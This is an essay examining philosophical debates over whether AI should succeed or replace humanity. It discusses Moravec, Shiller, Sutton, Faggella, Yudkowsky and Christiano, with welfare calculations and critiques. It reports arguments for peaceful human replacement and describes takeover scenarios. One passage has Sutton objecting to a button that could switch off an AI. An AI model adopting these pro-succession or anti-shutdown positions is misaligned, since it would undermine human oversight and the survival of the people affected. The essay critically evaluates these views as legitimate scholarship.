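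### The comparison with *Mein Kampf*

Platt reported in 1995 that Weizenbaum considered *Mind Children* as dangerous as Hitler's *Mein Kampf*. When Pörksen asked him about a similar remark, that Moravec was aiming at a "final solution to the question of humanity", Weizenbaum replied that of course Moravec did not practise the Hitler salute in front of the mirror each morning. He said the common ground was "the degradation of the human and the fantasy of a perfect new man", but that in Moravec's future the perfecting would leave no humans.

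Weizenbaum argued that portraying people as less than human helps make atrocities possible. The Nazis portrayed Jews as vermin, which made it easier to murder them. Minsky called the brain a "meat machine", and Weizenbaum pointed out that English has a separate word, flesh, for what is alive. Meat is dead, and one may fry or burn it. He thought that people who learned to see each other as meat machines would no longer feel bound to respect each other. He granted that his own history as "a German Jew" drew him to the Nazi analogy. He had used it before, in a 1983 New York Review of Books review of a book on Japan's computing programme, where he suggested that one of the book's sentences could have come from Goebbels at the burning of books in Berlin.

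The comparison with *Mein Kampf* is unfair to Moravec's book. Hitler wrote about enemies, while Moravec has none and offers the escape into machines to everybody. In a passage that Leithauser quotes, Moravec extends the offer to dolphins, elephants and perhaps giant squid, and hopes to save the information in the simplest organisms too. The book was tame enough for Kirkus Reviews (1988) to mistakenly assure readers that "the robots won't take over", and nobody could have misread *Mein Kampf* in a comparable way.

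"Meat machine" also differs from "vermin" because it applies to the speaker as well, rather than putting one group of people beneath the speaker. The phrase demeans people only if machines deserve no respect, and Moravec thought some machines would deserve a great deal. Weizenbaum said he objected to the words "nothing more than", because people do process information but are not merely information processors. His objection is reasonable, but many people have believed that the brain is a machine and still treated others kindly.

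He was more convincing when he said that such language makes the end of humanity seem bearable. Moravec wrote that the machines would go off to seek their fortunes "while we, their aged parents, silently fade away". In another passage, quoted on LibraryThing's page for *Mind Children*, the human race is "swept away by the tide of cultural change". Nobody is to blame for old age or tides, but engineers would build these machines, and some of the people fading away would be neither old nor willing. This criticism does not depend on the comparison to Hitler, which probably led many readers to defend Moravec when they might have questioned him.

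### The reviews, and the question of motive

The press was friendlier to *Mind Children*. In his *Washington Post* review, *Anything We Can Do They Can Do Better*, Perrin (1988) guessed that it was the most lurid book Harvard University Press had ever published, but he warned readers not to dismiss Moravec as a mad scientist. The review also covered a sober account of Japanese robots, which described factories that ran unattended at night and a construction robot that did the work of three plasterers. *The New York Times Book Review*, as quoted on the bookseller Fishpond's page, called *Mind Children* a "comprehensive and highly readable survey" of robotics.

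In *The New Yorker*, Leithauser complained that Moravec neglected the darker moral implications. He also noticed how Moravec gives robots feelings. Moravec first puts "pain" in quotation marks, as a name for a signal that interrupts what the robot is doing. Then he drops the quotation marks, and soon he describes a large robot as "shy" of people. A signal can interrupt a program without hurting anyone, so dropping the quotation marks assumes that robots have feelings without arguing for it.

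Leithauser also feared for art. He thought that *Hamlet* still moves us after centuries because we share its characters' helplessness before death, and that it would move immortals much less. He may be right, but that would be an odd reason to keep people mortal.

McCarthy seems not to have thought of moral objections when Harvard asked him about the manuscript. In *Review of Moravec's Mind Children*, he asks for wishful thinking about tiny computers to be acknowledged more frankly and for the spelling to be checked.

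Other critics asked why anyone would want to leave the body behind, and in 1989 the magazine *Whole Earth Review* held a forum called "Is the Body Obsolete?" An article in *Lingua Franca* presents Moravec as unhappy in his body and recalls that he once told a reporter he resented his "very insistent drives". Weizenbaum told Pörksen that Moravec despised the body. He also attributed "uterine envy" to a field full of men who spoke of their machines as children.

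Such diagnoses are entertaining but prove very little, since a man who builds robots out of envy may still build good ones. Motives matter more when someone asks to be trusted. If a scientist says that humanity should give way to machines, it helps to know that he never much liked being human, because he may undervalue what other people would lose.

### LaChat's immoral experiment

Michael LaChat, who taught at the Methodist Theological School in Ohio, asked what the machines themselves might suffer. LaChat, in *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics* (1986), argued in *AI Magazine* that a machine could in principle be a person. He found no evidence that thought ever happens without a brain, so he saw no reason why suitable hardware should not support it too. That makes building one an experiment that produces a person, and he judged it by the standards of medicine:

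1. Since the trials of Nazi doctors, medical codes have put avoiding harm to the subject above benefits to society.
2. They are therefore very suspicious of experiments that are not meant to help the subject.
3. The machine is not a sick person whom the experiment might cure, because it does not exist until the experiment succeeds.
4. Nobody can ensure that its life would be worth the risks, which might include pain or severe handicaps.
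5. So the experiment is "prima facie immoral", meaning wrong unless something outweighs the objection.

An obvious reply is that parents also create people who never asked to exist. LaChat answered that humanity needs children to survive, whereas AI is a luxury. But humanity doesn't need any particular couple to have a baby, and we don't condemn couples whose only reason for having one is that they want to. His better answer was that people have had children for so long that they know roughly what can go wrong, but nobody knows what could go wrong inside a new kind of mind.

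LaChat allowed that the experiment might be legitimate if its makers could guarantee a sound birth in advance. That would be nearly impossible for the first such machine, since he also thought we could probably learn what it needs only by trial and error. Researchers could start with simpler machines, as medical researchers start with animals, but LaChat warned that consciousness might appear unexpectedly along the way.

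If the machine were a person, it would presumably have rights. LaChat went through the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and, at the article against slavery, asked whether slavery wasn't the very purpose of robotics. He compared a robot built for a single task to a baby engineered without arms to become a great soccer player. The problem of servitude applies to Moravec's plan, which begins with robots that serve people. Platt compared the people in that period to slave owners whose servants never complain. The same problem faces anyone who hopes to avoid supersession by keeping the machines obedient.

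LaChat also questioned Weizenbaum's view of judgement. According to one theory, the right action is the one approved by an ideal judge who knows all the facts, takes no side, stays calm and can vividly imagine how everyone involved feels. A machine might do better than people on all of these except imagining feelings, and LaChat saw no reason in principle why it couldn't learn empathy too. Weizenbaum's best answer would be that somebody has to be responsible for a decision. Defendants can appeal to a human judge's conscience, or vote out the politicians who appointed the judge, but it's not clear whom they could hold to account for a machine's decision.

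### Athanasiou and the bank clerk

Tom Athanasiou discussed responsibility in *Mind Games*, a mid-1980s article in Processed World, a radical magazine produced largely by San Francisco office workers. He imagined a bank customer who meets an arbitrary rule and is told that "the computer can't do it". The customer gives up, even though a person chose the rule. Athanasiou saw this as a shift of power from individuals to institutions, and he feared that a bureaucracy that could talk would be even harder to argue with.

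Weizenbaum thought talk of machine minds distracted people from who was paying for them. In October 1983 the Pentagon's research agency had announced a five-year, $600 million programme whose aims included self-operating tanks. Many AI researchers were liberals, but few rebelled. Some told him the systems wouldn't work, and most believed the military would get whatever it wanted anyway, an excuse that resembled Moravec's boulder.

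Athanasiou compared expert systems with Frederick Taylor's studies of factory work, which broke skilled jobs into simple steps, taking control away from workers. He predicted that mental work might be easier to automate than manual work. That looks right in 2026, when AI is better at writing software than at cleaning bathrooms. He also reported that a medical program called MYCIN was made to display the words "you taught me" when it drew on its stored knowledge, to win over reluctant doctors. The designers of a system for managing tank warfare borrowed the phrase.

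Yet he did not think that a clever machine would insult human dignity. He wrote that intelligence exists throughout nature and that people should look for their dignity elsewhere. Weizenbaum took a similar view. When Pörksen suggested to him that AI's failures might give people new confidence in themselves, Weizenbaum called this nonsense because it still measures people against machines.

### If the machines worked as promised

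Suppose Moravec was right about the technology, and the machines turned out to be brilliant, conscious and happy. Objections to the possibility of such machines would then fail, including the doubts about computer minds in Penrose (1990), *Matter Over Mind*. Weizenbaum's forecast to Pörksen that the machines were many generations away would also fail if they came within a few decades. The objections to motive would hardly matter, since a child can turn out well whatever its parents' motives were.

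LaChat's objection would still apply to the failed attempts, though it would no longer apply to the finished machines. If engineers made a thousand miserable minds before they made a happy one, the happy one would not have consented on behalf of the others, and its happiness would not help them.

Athanasiou's objection would grow stronger as long as people owned the machines, because whoever controlled them could do without everyone else's labour and perhaps their consent. If the machines then took over from their owners, people would still have no say in how they lived.

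Weizenbaum told Pörksen that he saw little point in debating feasibility with people like Moravec. Part of his objection, the case against contempt for human beings, would hold however capable machines became. But a person could love humanity, feel no contempt for the body, and still believe that something better should eventually replace us. To answer that person, Weizenbaum would have to explain why humans should continue even if something better could take their place. He said that every human being is a special case with a history that no machine could share, but every conscious machine would also have a history that no human could share.

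## Is it a prejudice to prefer humans to more capable machines?

Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (*Bioethics*, 2017) takes up the question Weizenbaum left open. Shiller sees "something selfish" in the fear that machines will end our species, and argues that arranging our own extinction may be the responsible thing to do.

People who argue about AI in public rarely question whether human extinction would be bad. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to analyze the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. On extinction, optimists and pessimists differed mainly over what would happen and why. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both treated human extinction as unacceptable. Shiller disputes that shared value, so better forecasts would not resolve his disagreement with them.

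### Shiller's argument

His case has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally, so that they can fall in love, feel joy and appreciate a theorem.
2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out human failings such as cruelty, arbitrary bias and the decay of old age.
3. If a fairly small sacrifice on our part would make life much better for those who come after us, we should make it, even if different individuals come to exist as a result.
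4. Resources are limited, and the land, energy and materials that support human lives could support much better artificial ones.
5. So once such creatures are possible, we should engineer the extinction of humanity and devote the resources to them.

Shiller's conclusion is milder than it sounds. He rules out force and does not ask anyone to commit suicide. People would have artificial children instead of biological ones, or each generation would be much smaller than the last, and the final humans would have their artificial offspring for company. He says that replacing ourselves would be the "good and decent thing" for our species to do, but not that anyone has a duty to take part.

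The argument depends mostly on its third premise. Suppose we burn coal for a small gain and damage the climate for centuries. Different policies lead different couples to meet and have different children, so the people who suffer would never have existed if we had stopped. We have not made any of them worse off, yet most of us think we have done wrong. Shiller infers that what matters is how well future people live, whoever they turn out to be. He then argues that if we should not lower their well-being for a small gain, we should also raise it when that takes only a small sacrifice, because nobody has found a good reason to treat the two cases differently.

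Shiller does not consider a middle position. Perhaps burning the coal is wrong because it gives people bad lives, and we owe future people good lives but not the best possible ones. A couple who raise a happy child have done nothing wrong, even if a different child would have been happier. This position seems more plausible than the claim he offers his critics, that we owe future generations little. But it also has a problem, because it would allow us to give up a paradise for a trivial gain as long as our descendants' lives stayed decent.

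Shiller supports the second premise by pointing out that our vices come from our evolutionary history and that an intelligent being need not have them. But machines will have a history too. If Hendrycks is right about competition among AI systems, it could make them deceitful, just as competition made us deceitful.

Shiller answers three objections. The first is that imperfection makes life deeper. He replies that designers can give machines whatever imperfections benefit them, and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if humans had exactly the right amount of misery. The second is that medicine might perfect human beings. He replies that starting from scratch would probably still be easier than repairing bodies that nobody designed for repair, and that human bodies would still need farmland. The third is that humans add to the world's diversity. He replies that machines could add more,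 and that a "token number" of people could live on in small communities.

Shiller also thinks a stronger thesis is about as plausible as his own, namely that we should eradicate all animal life on Earth and use the resources for artificial creatures. Some readers will take this as a sign that his argument has gone wrong. He says that people who reject his conclusion can read the paper as a case against one of its assumptions.

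By the same argument, the machines should presumably make way for a still better design once one existed. But Shiller imagines them as eternally healthy, so they could not die out in comfort, and replacing them would do much more harm. Under his principle, we should therefore step aside partly because we are going to die anyway.

Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, conclude instead that humans collectively have "absolute intrinsic value" and that we should build successors only to rescue some of that value if a disaster such as an incurable virus threatens to wipe us out. In reply to a critic, they added that they do not want anyone to create successors in order to "accelerate our extinction as we are imperfect entities". But they trace our value to being sentient, conscious and rational, and Shiller's machines would be all three. Their argument shows why it would be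 terrible to lose everyone who has these qualities, but not why those who have them must be human.

### Page and Musk

*Speciesism* means giving a being's interests less weight merely because of its species. *Science and Speciesism* traces the word to the 1970s, when the philosopher Peter Singer popularised it in defence of animals. Shiller makes a similar charge on behalf of machines, comparing our attachment to our species with biases in favour of our own sex or race.

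Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly accused Elon Musk of this prejudice in person. The best account is *Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times article by Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023), which places the quarrel at Musk's 44th birthday party in the Napa Valley in July 2015. Page looked forward to a digital utopia, Musk feared that the machines would destroy humanity, and Page called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over the digital life of the future. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk tells a similar story but, according to Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'*, dates it to a party in 2013.

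Musk has told the story often. In a retelling quoted by Fortune (2023), he says he answered, "Well, what team are you on Larry?" Fortune (2026) reported that in April 2026 he testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that the company exists because of Page's remark. He had an interest in persuading the jury that OpenAI began as a project to protect humanity. But the physicist Max Tegmark also described the two men's argument, including the accusation, in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*.

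If Musk said only what these accounts report, the charge was unfair. He would be a speciesist if he thought that a machine's pain mattered less than the same pain in a person just because the machine wasn't human. Wanting people to survive doesn't require that belief, just as a tenant can refuse to move out for a more deserving family without thinking that the family's interests count for less than his.

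One way to test for bias is to swap the roles. Suppose contented machines had lived on a planet for thousands of years, and happier, cleverer humans arrived to take it over. Someone who sided with the machines in that case and with the humans in ours would be favouring residents, whatever they were made of. Shiller could reply that residents have no special claim when nobody is evicting them, as in his peaceful version. The preference for humans would then need a justification beyond fairness to existing residents.

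### Capability and worth

We don't rank people's claims by intelligence. A hospital, for example, does not give a physicist more pain relief than a porter. Yet enthusiasts for machine successors often stress how capable the machines will be. Shapiro, who once accepted the case for replacement, now calls the step from "superior" to "must take over the cosmos" a "non sequitur from hell" in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (2026).

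But we do seem to rank animals by something like capability. Most people would save a child before a chicken, and many would explain this by saying that the child has a richer mental life. By that reasoning, a machine with a still richer mental life might matter more than we do, just as we matter more than chickens. A believer in human equality can answer that anyone who can reflect on their life and make plans for it counts fully, and that being cleverer adds nothing. This threshold explains the hospital case, but we have placed it suspiciously close below ourselves, and it leaves out newborn babies, who can't make plans either.

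Even if machines mattered more than we do, it would not follow that we should make way for them. Most of us think a person matters more than a gorilla, but few want to clear out the last gorillas so that more people can live in the forest.

None of this affects Shiller's argument, which depends on how well the machines would live. By his reasoning, a happy machine of modest intelligence would be a better successor than a brilliant but unhappy one.

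### People who are alive now

People alive today have plans, friends and unfinished work. A happier successor would not compensate them for losing these, any more than a stranger's good health makes up for your illness. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) calls it the "consensus view" that extinction would be bad at least insofar as it caused suffering or cut lives short. Torres adds that extinction might be worse than other disasters that killed nearly as many people, because people could no longer comfort each other with the thought that it wasn't the end of the world.

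This is a very strong objection to a violent takeover. Shiller would agree, since he wants everyone to live out their lives. Torres holds that extinction can be bad only because of how it comes about, so if everyone freely chose not to have children, nothing bad would have happened. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, whom Torres discusses, reaches a related conclusion about right and wrong. On the moral theory she examines, an act is wrong if it breaks a principle that nobody could reasonably reject, and people could reasonably reject a principle that permitted extinction only if it harmed existing people against their will.

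But these views imply only that peaceful extinction would be acceptable. They give us no reason to bring it about, because nobody is worse off if the happier machines never exist.

Peaceful replacement might also harm existing people more than Shiller supposes. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that valuing something usually involves wanting it to last. A woman who has spent her life on a choir, a language or a school would lose something if she knew that nobody would carry it on, even if she died peacefully at ninety. Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, argues that artificial beings could make our lives more meaningful, partly by continuing human-like lives after we die. If they sang in the choir and loved it, she might be content. But people could create artificial offspring for this reason and still have children.

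Replacing humanity peacefully would also be difficult in practice, because a great many of the world's eight billion people will want biological children whatever philosophers tell them. Shiller suggests that a right to reproductive autonomy may entitle them to do so. If they have children, humanity does not die out, and if a government stops them, the replacement is no longer the harmless one he defended. So his thesis is really that it would be good if everyone happened to choose extinction, which is much less alarming than his paper's title.

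### Loyalty to one's own kind

Perhaps it is acceptable simply to prefer our own kind. The philosopher Bernard Williams defended this view in his lecture "The Human Prejudice". In *A Sensible Speciesism?*, Grau (2016) explains and defends Williams's argument.

Williams starts by denying that there is any cosmic point of view from which humans, or anything else, could be important. Things matter only to someone, and humans matter more to us, which needs no cosmic justification. Critics of speciesism usually say that we should care instead about qualities such as rationality or the capacity to suffer. Williams asks why those qualities matter. If they matter because they matter to us, then so does being human. If they are "simply better", the critic is assuming a cosmic point of view again, one that favors qualities we happen to have.

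Williams then imagines aliens who are wiser and better than we are and who conclude that removing us would improve the universe. He thinks that someone who has given up loyalty to humanity might have to collaborate with them. The rest of us could resist out of "loyalty to, or identity with, one's species", much as a people may defend its culture against a conqueror. Musk made a similar appeal when he asked which team Page was on.

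The bioethicist Julian Savulescu objects that a racist could say the same about race. He also thinks species membership is arbitrary because it depends on chromosomes and the ability to interbreed. If we discovered that half of our neighbours were made of silicon, we probably wouldn't mind much, which suggests to him that we never cared about their species. Grau replies that "human" in Williams's sense is an everyday idea, much older than genetics, and that we would still count the silicon neighbours as human.

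That is a good answer to Savulescu, but if silicon neighbours can be human in the sense that matters, then machines that grew up among us, told our jokes and came to our funerals might become human in that sense too. Loyalty to our kind would then give us less reason to object to their taking our place.

The comparison with race is harder to dismiss. Grau says that racists typically invent justifications, such as false claims about intelligence, whereas most people treat "it's a human being" as a reason that needs no further support. But a racist who stopped inventing justifications would be no more respectable. It is more useful to ask what loyalty permits. A father may save his own child from a fire before he saves two strangers, but he may not burn down the strangers' house to keep his child warm. Similarly, loyalty to humanity can justify refusing to step aside for machines without justifying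 cruelty to them. But if machines were loyal to their own kind, Williams would have to admit that they could have as good a reason to resist us as we have to resist them.

Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, tries to turn partiality into a formula. An agent should value an outcome at

S = Σ c · w

where w is the well-being of each individual and c, between 0 and 1, measures how much of the agent's own pattern of memories, values and relationships that individual carries. If c is 1 for the agent and 0 for everyone else, the agent is an egoist. If c is 1 for everybody, the agent is a utilitarian, who would accept being replaced by anyone slightly happier. Hendrycks wants something in between, and he applies the same rule to communities. A vast population of machines that shared almost none of our history would have a c close to zero, so the community would have little reason to give up its place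 to them.

The formula gives the answer most people want, but some of its details are odd. Hendrycks divides the credit for each piece of the pattern among everyone who carries it, so that trillions of identical machines can't dominate the total. By the same rule, a woman's happiness counts for slightly less to her town whenever somebody else learns her songs. Hendrycks also wants machines to enter society slowly and form lasting ties with people, which would raise their c over time, so his theory is a better objection to sudden replacement than to gradual replacement.

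### Keeping what exists

In *Rescuing conservatism*, G. A. Cohen (2011) defends a bias towards keeping what is valuable, even when something more valuable could replace it. Suppose a museum could destroy a fine old painting and use the materials to make a slightly better one. Most of us would be appalled, even though the world would contain more beauty. Cohen, a Marxist, thought this attitude was reasonable. We can value a thing as the particular thing it is, or because of its special relation to us, and an improved substitute won't do in either case.

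Cohen's argument applies well to humanity. Someone can admit that the machines would be happier, kinder and better at music, and still want people to exist. Unlike Williams's argument, it doesn't depend on being human, so an alien visiting Earth could have the same reason to leave us here.

Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, points out that someone who wants to produce the most value can explain many such cases by counting an object's history as part of its value. The old painting is then worth more than its replacement because it is old. But enough happiness could still outweigh the value of that history. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, bases the reason to keep something on people's attachments to it, which are painful to break. On this view, the reason to keep humanity would weaken if later generations cared less about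 it, and a long enough campaign for replacement might remove that reason.

Cohen's bias is also not absolute, and *The Truth in Conservatism* (Harry, 2007) quotes him asking readers not to expect him to say how much weight it should have. So a defender of replacement can accept the bias and claim that the machines' superiority outweighs it. Shiller also replies that a token population would preserve the species. But people who want to keep humanity usually want to keep Brazil and the Bengali language as well, and a few villages would not be enough for that. Finally, the bias would eventually favor the machines. Once they had lived here for a thousand years, they would be the valuable thing that already existed, and Cohen's argument would count against bringing us back.

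### Ten billion people and a hundred billion machines

A numerical example shows how strong these reasons have to be. According to the total view in ethics, one outcome is better than another if it contains more total welfare. Suppose that ten billion people each have 50 units of welfare ahead of them, where 0 is a life neither good nor bad, and that the same resources could instead support a hundred billion machines with 80 units each. The figures below are in billions of units.

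| Outcome | People | Machines | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Machines only | 0 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Both, with people using 1% of resources | 500 | 7,920 | 8,420 |
| Both, with people using 10% of resources | 500 | 7,200 | 7,700 |

Between people and machines, the total view favours the machines by 16 to 1. It would still favour them if each machine had only 6 units, a far worse life than ours. Hendrycks gives a more extreme case, in which a hundred trillion machines with lives barely worth living outweigh a billion joyful humans. This is a version of what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. So the total view does not favour better beings as such, since a large enough number of worse ones can outweigh them.

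Averaging avoids that result, since it ranks a life of 50 above a life of 6. But it has the nasty consequence of ranking a world without people above one where the people and all hundred billion machines live together and neither group is worse off for it. The average would be 8,500/110, or about 77, with the people and 80 without them.

If the machines take over by killing everyone, people lose 500 billion units. If we count harm to existing people more heavily than benefits to new beings, the verdict changes once the weight exceeds 16. In Shiller's peaceful version, people live out their lives, and the choice is only about who makes up the next generation. Choosing machines then produces a gain of 7,500 billion units. If the prospect of dying out harms each living person by 5 units, or 50 billion in all, the weight would have to exceed 150 to change the verdict. The claims of living people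 are therefore a much weaker reason to oppose peaceful replacement than to oppose a violent takeover.

A large enough number of machines can also overcome any fixed weight. With a thousand times as many machines, the first threshold rises from 16 to 16,000. But people who condemn killing everyone to make room for happier beings usually think that people have a right not to be killed and that nobody has a right to be created, not that the killing is wrong only up to a certain number of beings. If they are right, the number of machines makes no difference to whether the killing is wrong.

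Whether people and machines can coexist makes the biggest difference. If people need only 1% of the resources, even the total view favours keeping them, because their 500 billion units exceed the 80 billion that the machines give up. The two amounts are equal at 6.25%. At 10%, the total view favours removing people, but the gain is only 300 billion units, and anyone who gives human welfare more than 1.6 times the weight of machine welfare would still keep them. Without coexistence, the weight had to be more than 16. A mild loyalty to our own kind, or a mild bias towards keeping what exists, would therefore be enough to keep people on a shared Earth, but not if the only alternative were a hundred billion happier machines.

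## What kind of successor do today's defenders of succession want?

Shiller could stipulate that his machines were kind and happy, but anyone who wants real machines to take over has to say what would make them fit to do so. Moravec mostly trusted that machines people had built and taught would carry on what people cared about, as children do. Today's defenders of succession share his confidence that it is coming, but some would welcome only certain kinds of machine.

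### Sutton's four steps

Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta received the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, in March 2025. He helped to found reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to get more reward. In *AI Succession*, a talk he recorded for a 2023 conference in Shanghai, he argued that people should prepare for the succession and not fear it. He gave his reasoning again in September 2025, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

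1. No government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human level but will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that either AI or humans who have augmented themselves with it will inevitably succeed us. The second possibility makes his forecast milder than Moravec's, since augmented humans might still count as us.

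Sutton probably doesn't need the second step, since engineers built the language models of 2026 without understanding in detail how they work, and this hasn't slowed them down much. He does need the fourth, which is less certain than he suggests when he calls all four "sure to happen". Among people, the most intelligent don't reliably end up with the power. Sutton could answer that the differences among people are tiny compared with the difference between people and chimpanzees, whose survival now depends on us. But people design the machines and have some say in their goals, as chimpanzees never did with us. A program can also beat everyone at chess without owning anything or trying to. The fourth step is still plausible, because people may well hand power to machines that make better decisions.

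So far this is only a forecast. Sutton says it covers both good and bad outcomes, and that he is trying to be realistic and to ask how we should feel. He first expresses approval in his next answer, when he encourages people to think positively about it.

His first reason is that people have tried to understand themselves for thousands of years, so finding out what intelligence is would be a great success for science and the humanities. It would be, but that doesn't give us a reason to make way for intelligent machines, just as nobody treated the discovery of how a virus multiplies as a reason to make way for the virus.

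Sutton then asks people to take the point of view of the universe. Dust came first, then stars, then life on the planets that stars made, and now life is producing designed things. Plants, animals and people are replicators, which can copy themselves without understanding how they work. Machines that understood their own design could change it in different ways and at different speeds. He counts the arrival of designed things as one of the four great stages of the universe and says we should be proud of it.

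Like Moravec, he judges the worth of things by the order in which they happen. Even as a pattern, the sequence gives little support to replacement. Stars remained after planets formed, and planets remained after life appeared, so the sequence most naturally suggests that designed beings would exist alongside living ones. The contrast between replication and design is also less sharp than he makes it. In reinforcement learning, engineers choose the learning method and the rewards, then find out what the program has learned, which is more like bringing up a child than drawing plans for a bridge.

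Sutton thinks that we can choose whether to see the machines as our offspring and celebrate them, or as strangers and be horrified. Patel replied that kinship would be little reassurance, because the Nazis were human too, and we would still worry about handing power to the next generation if we learned that they would be Nazis. Sutton answered that most people have no influence over who controls the atom bombs anyway, and that the world is currently "pretty bad", so he is open to change. Patel pointed out that a Russian in the 1900s could have said the same about the tsar, and would still have been wise to ask what kind of change would follow.

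Sutton also dislikes the feeling of entitlement in "we are here first". He finds it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future must go one's own way, and would prefer people to work on their own lives and families. This is good advice for most people, but it is odd coming from someone who wants superintelligence built, because an engineer who builds humanity's successor imposes a future on far more people than someone who asks him to wait. Later in the interview Sutton agreed that change should be voluntary and not imposed on people, and called this "a very important point", but no existing plan for superintelligence meets that condition.

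Sutton was less accommodating with David A. Price, whose *Wall Street Journal* essay calls people with such views "cheerful apocalyptics", according to Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*. In an excerpt in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Sutton compares AIs to children and asks whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. When Price asked whether he would be at peace if the AIs decided to wipe out humanity, Sutton began his answer by saying that there was nothing sacred about human DNA.

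No decent parent wants the button, but parents can do without it because a child starts out weak, takes some twenty years to grow up, and then lives among millions of adults who are about as strong and can call the police. If a toddler could kill everyone on Earth, even loving parents would want some way to stop her. And since most of us were worried about the people who carry human DNA, we can agree that the DNA isn't sacred and still object to killing them.

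### Faggella's conditions

Sutton was reluctant to say which values the machines should have. When Patel suggested prosocial ones, he asked whether there were any values everyone could agree on. Patel thought not, but said that parents can still teach their children to be honest and to refuse to do harm.

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher who hosts a series of interviews on the subject, is more demanding. He defines a "worthy successor" as an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that we would gladly let it decide the future instead of humanity. In his essays he stresses two qualities above others. The machine must be conscious, with an inner life at least as rich as ours. It must also have autopoiesis, a biological term for the way living things make and maintain themselves. Faggella extends the term to include the power to keep growing, acquire new abilities, and discover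 kinds of value that no human has thought of.

Faggella's approval is therefore conditional. Moravec's machines qualified because of where they came from, but Faggella would consider a machine unworthy if it felt nothing or settled into doing one thing forever, even if it came from us and knew all our books. Someone who accepts these conditions can believe in succession and still oppose every machine that a company proposes to build. They would even have a reason to support a long delay, because an unworthy machine that took over might prevent a worthy one from ever existing.

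The machines in the usual takeover stories would make poor successors. In an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, people ask a machine to cure cancer, and it gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. The machine is very capable, but Faggella has no more reason than anyone else to welcome it.

But the two conditions seem too weak. They don't rule out a conscious machine that keeps acquiring new powers, enjoys cruelty, and keeps discovering new forms of it. Moravec's "expanded possibilities" didn't rule that out either. Faggella could add that the machine must be kind and have good experiences, and most people would find that successor much more attractive. But he would then have to defend a list of values, which Sutton avoided doing.

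Testing for these qualities is harder still. The indicators that Butlin and Long proposed cannot settle whether a machine is conscious. Researchers can test for autopoiesis by watching whether a system keeps acquiring skills, but the kind Faggella wants would unfold over centuries, and a year in a laboratory would show very little of it.

Even a good test would pass many unworthy machines if worthy ones were rare. Suppose one candidate in a hundred is worthy, and a test passes every worthy machine and only 5% of the others. Out of 10,000 candidates, 100 worthy machines would pass, along with 495 unworthy ones, so a machine that passed would have about a 17% chance of being worthy. The odds get worse if developers train their machines to pass the test.

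Faggella's guests do not all have the same successor in mind. The title of his interview with the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the "Successor"*, suggests a whole civilisation rather than a single machine, and such a civilisation might include people. The former congressman Brad Carson went further at a symposium on worthy successors in New York, saying that he wanted AI to be a tool that allows human flourishing. Faggella told him that they were probably in the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

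### Would the machines want anything worth wanting?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that very few possible machines would make a good future. He thought the future would contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it derive reliably and in detail from human morality.

Yudkowsky thinks a mind could share nearly all our values and still create a future with almost nothing of value in it. A mind that lacked only our dislike of boredom might work out which single experience was best and repeat it until the stars went out. One that lacked only our concern for conscious experience might fill the galaxy with discoveries that nobody ever enjoyed.

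Suppose the worth of a future depends on ten things, and a machine gets nine perfectly right and ignores the tenth. If the ten contributions add up, the future is 90% as good as it could be. If they multiply, it is worth nothing, and even a machine that got each of the ten 90% right would produce only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the possible value.

Yudkowsky claims only that several values work by multiplication, not that all of them do. Consciousness is a good example, since it is hard to see what would be good about a world that nobody experienced. Boredom is a weaker example, because most of us would rank a billion years of the same blissful afternoon well above an empty universe, even though it would be a terrible waste. So his argument gives strong reasons to be careful about a few values and weaker reasons to insist on the rest.

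People differ a great deal in their values and still recognise one another's lives as worth living, but an optimist can't assume the same would hold for machines. Though a Roman senator would have found our morals very strange, he got bored, loved his children and enjoyed a good dinner, because he had the same kind of brain as we do. A machine might not share any of these traits. Moravec and Yudkowsky agree that inheritance is what matters, but Moravec expected it to happen more or less by itself, whereas Yudkowsky thinks someone has to get it right deliberately.

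Language models complicate this because they can explain why an endlessly repeated afternoon would be a waste. But one can understand what people value without valuing it, as a con man understands his victims' hopes.

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, took up the same question in *When Is Unaligned AI Morally Valuable?* (2018). An unaligned AI is one whose goals differ from its makers' goals. Christiano noticed that many people feel we should be happy for our AI descendants whatever they choose to do. These people admit that a machine that turned the universe into paperclips would be a bad heir, but they doubt that a real AI would have such dull goals.

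Christiano traces this feeling to the comparison with children and suggests an equally accurate comparison with corporations, which we also create. An optimist imagines our automated children spreading through space and making their own strange kind of art, but we could equally imagine an automated PepsiCo doing the same and making its own strange kind of profit. He says that neither comparison is good enough to settle the matter.

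He also separates two questions that defenders of succession tend to conflate: whether a machine deserves moral concern, so that it would be wrong to hurt it, and whether it would be a good successor, so that we should be content for it to decide what happens after us. A machine might deserve moral concern and still be a bad successor. This distinction undercuts much of the sympathy for machine successors, which Christiano expected to grow because companies would be able to design AI systems to attract it.

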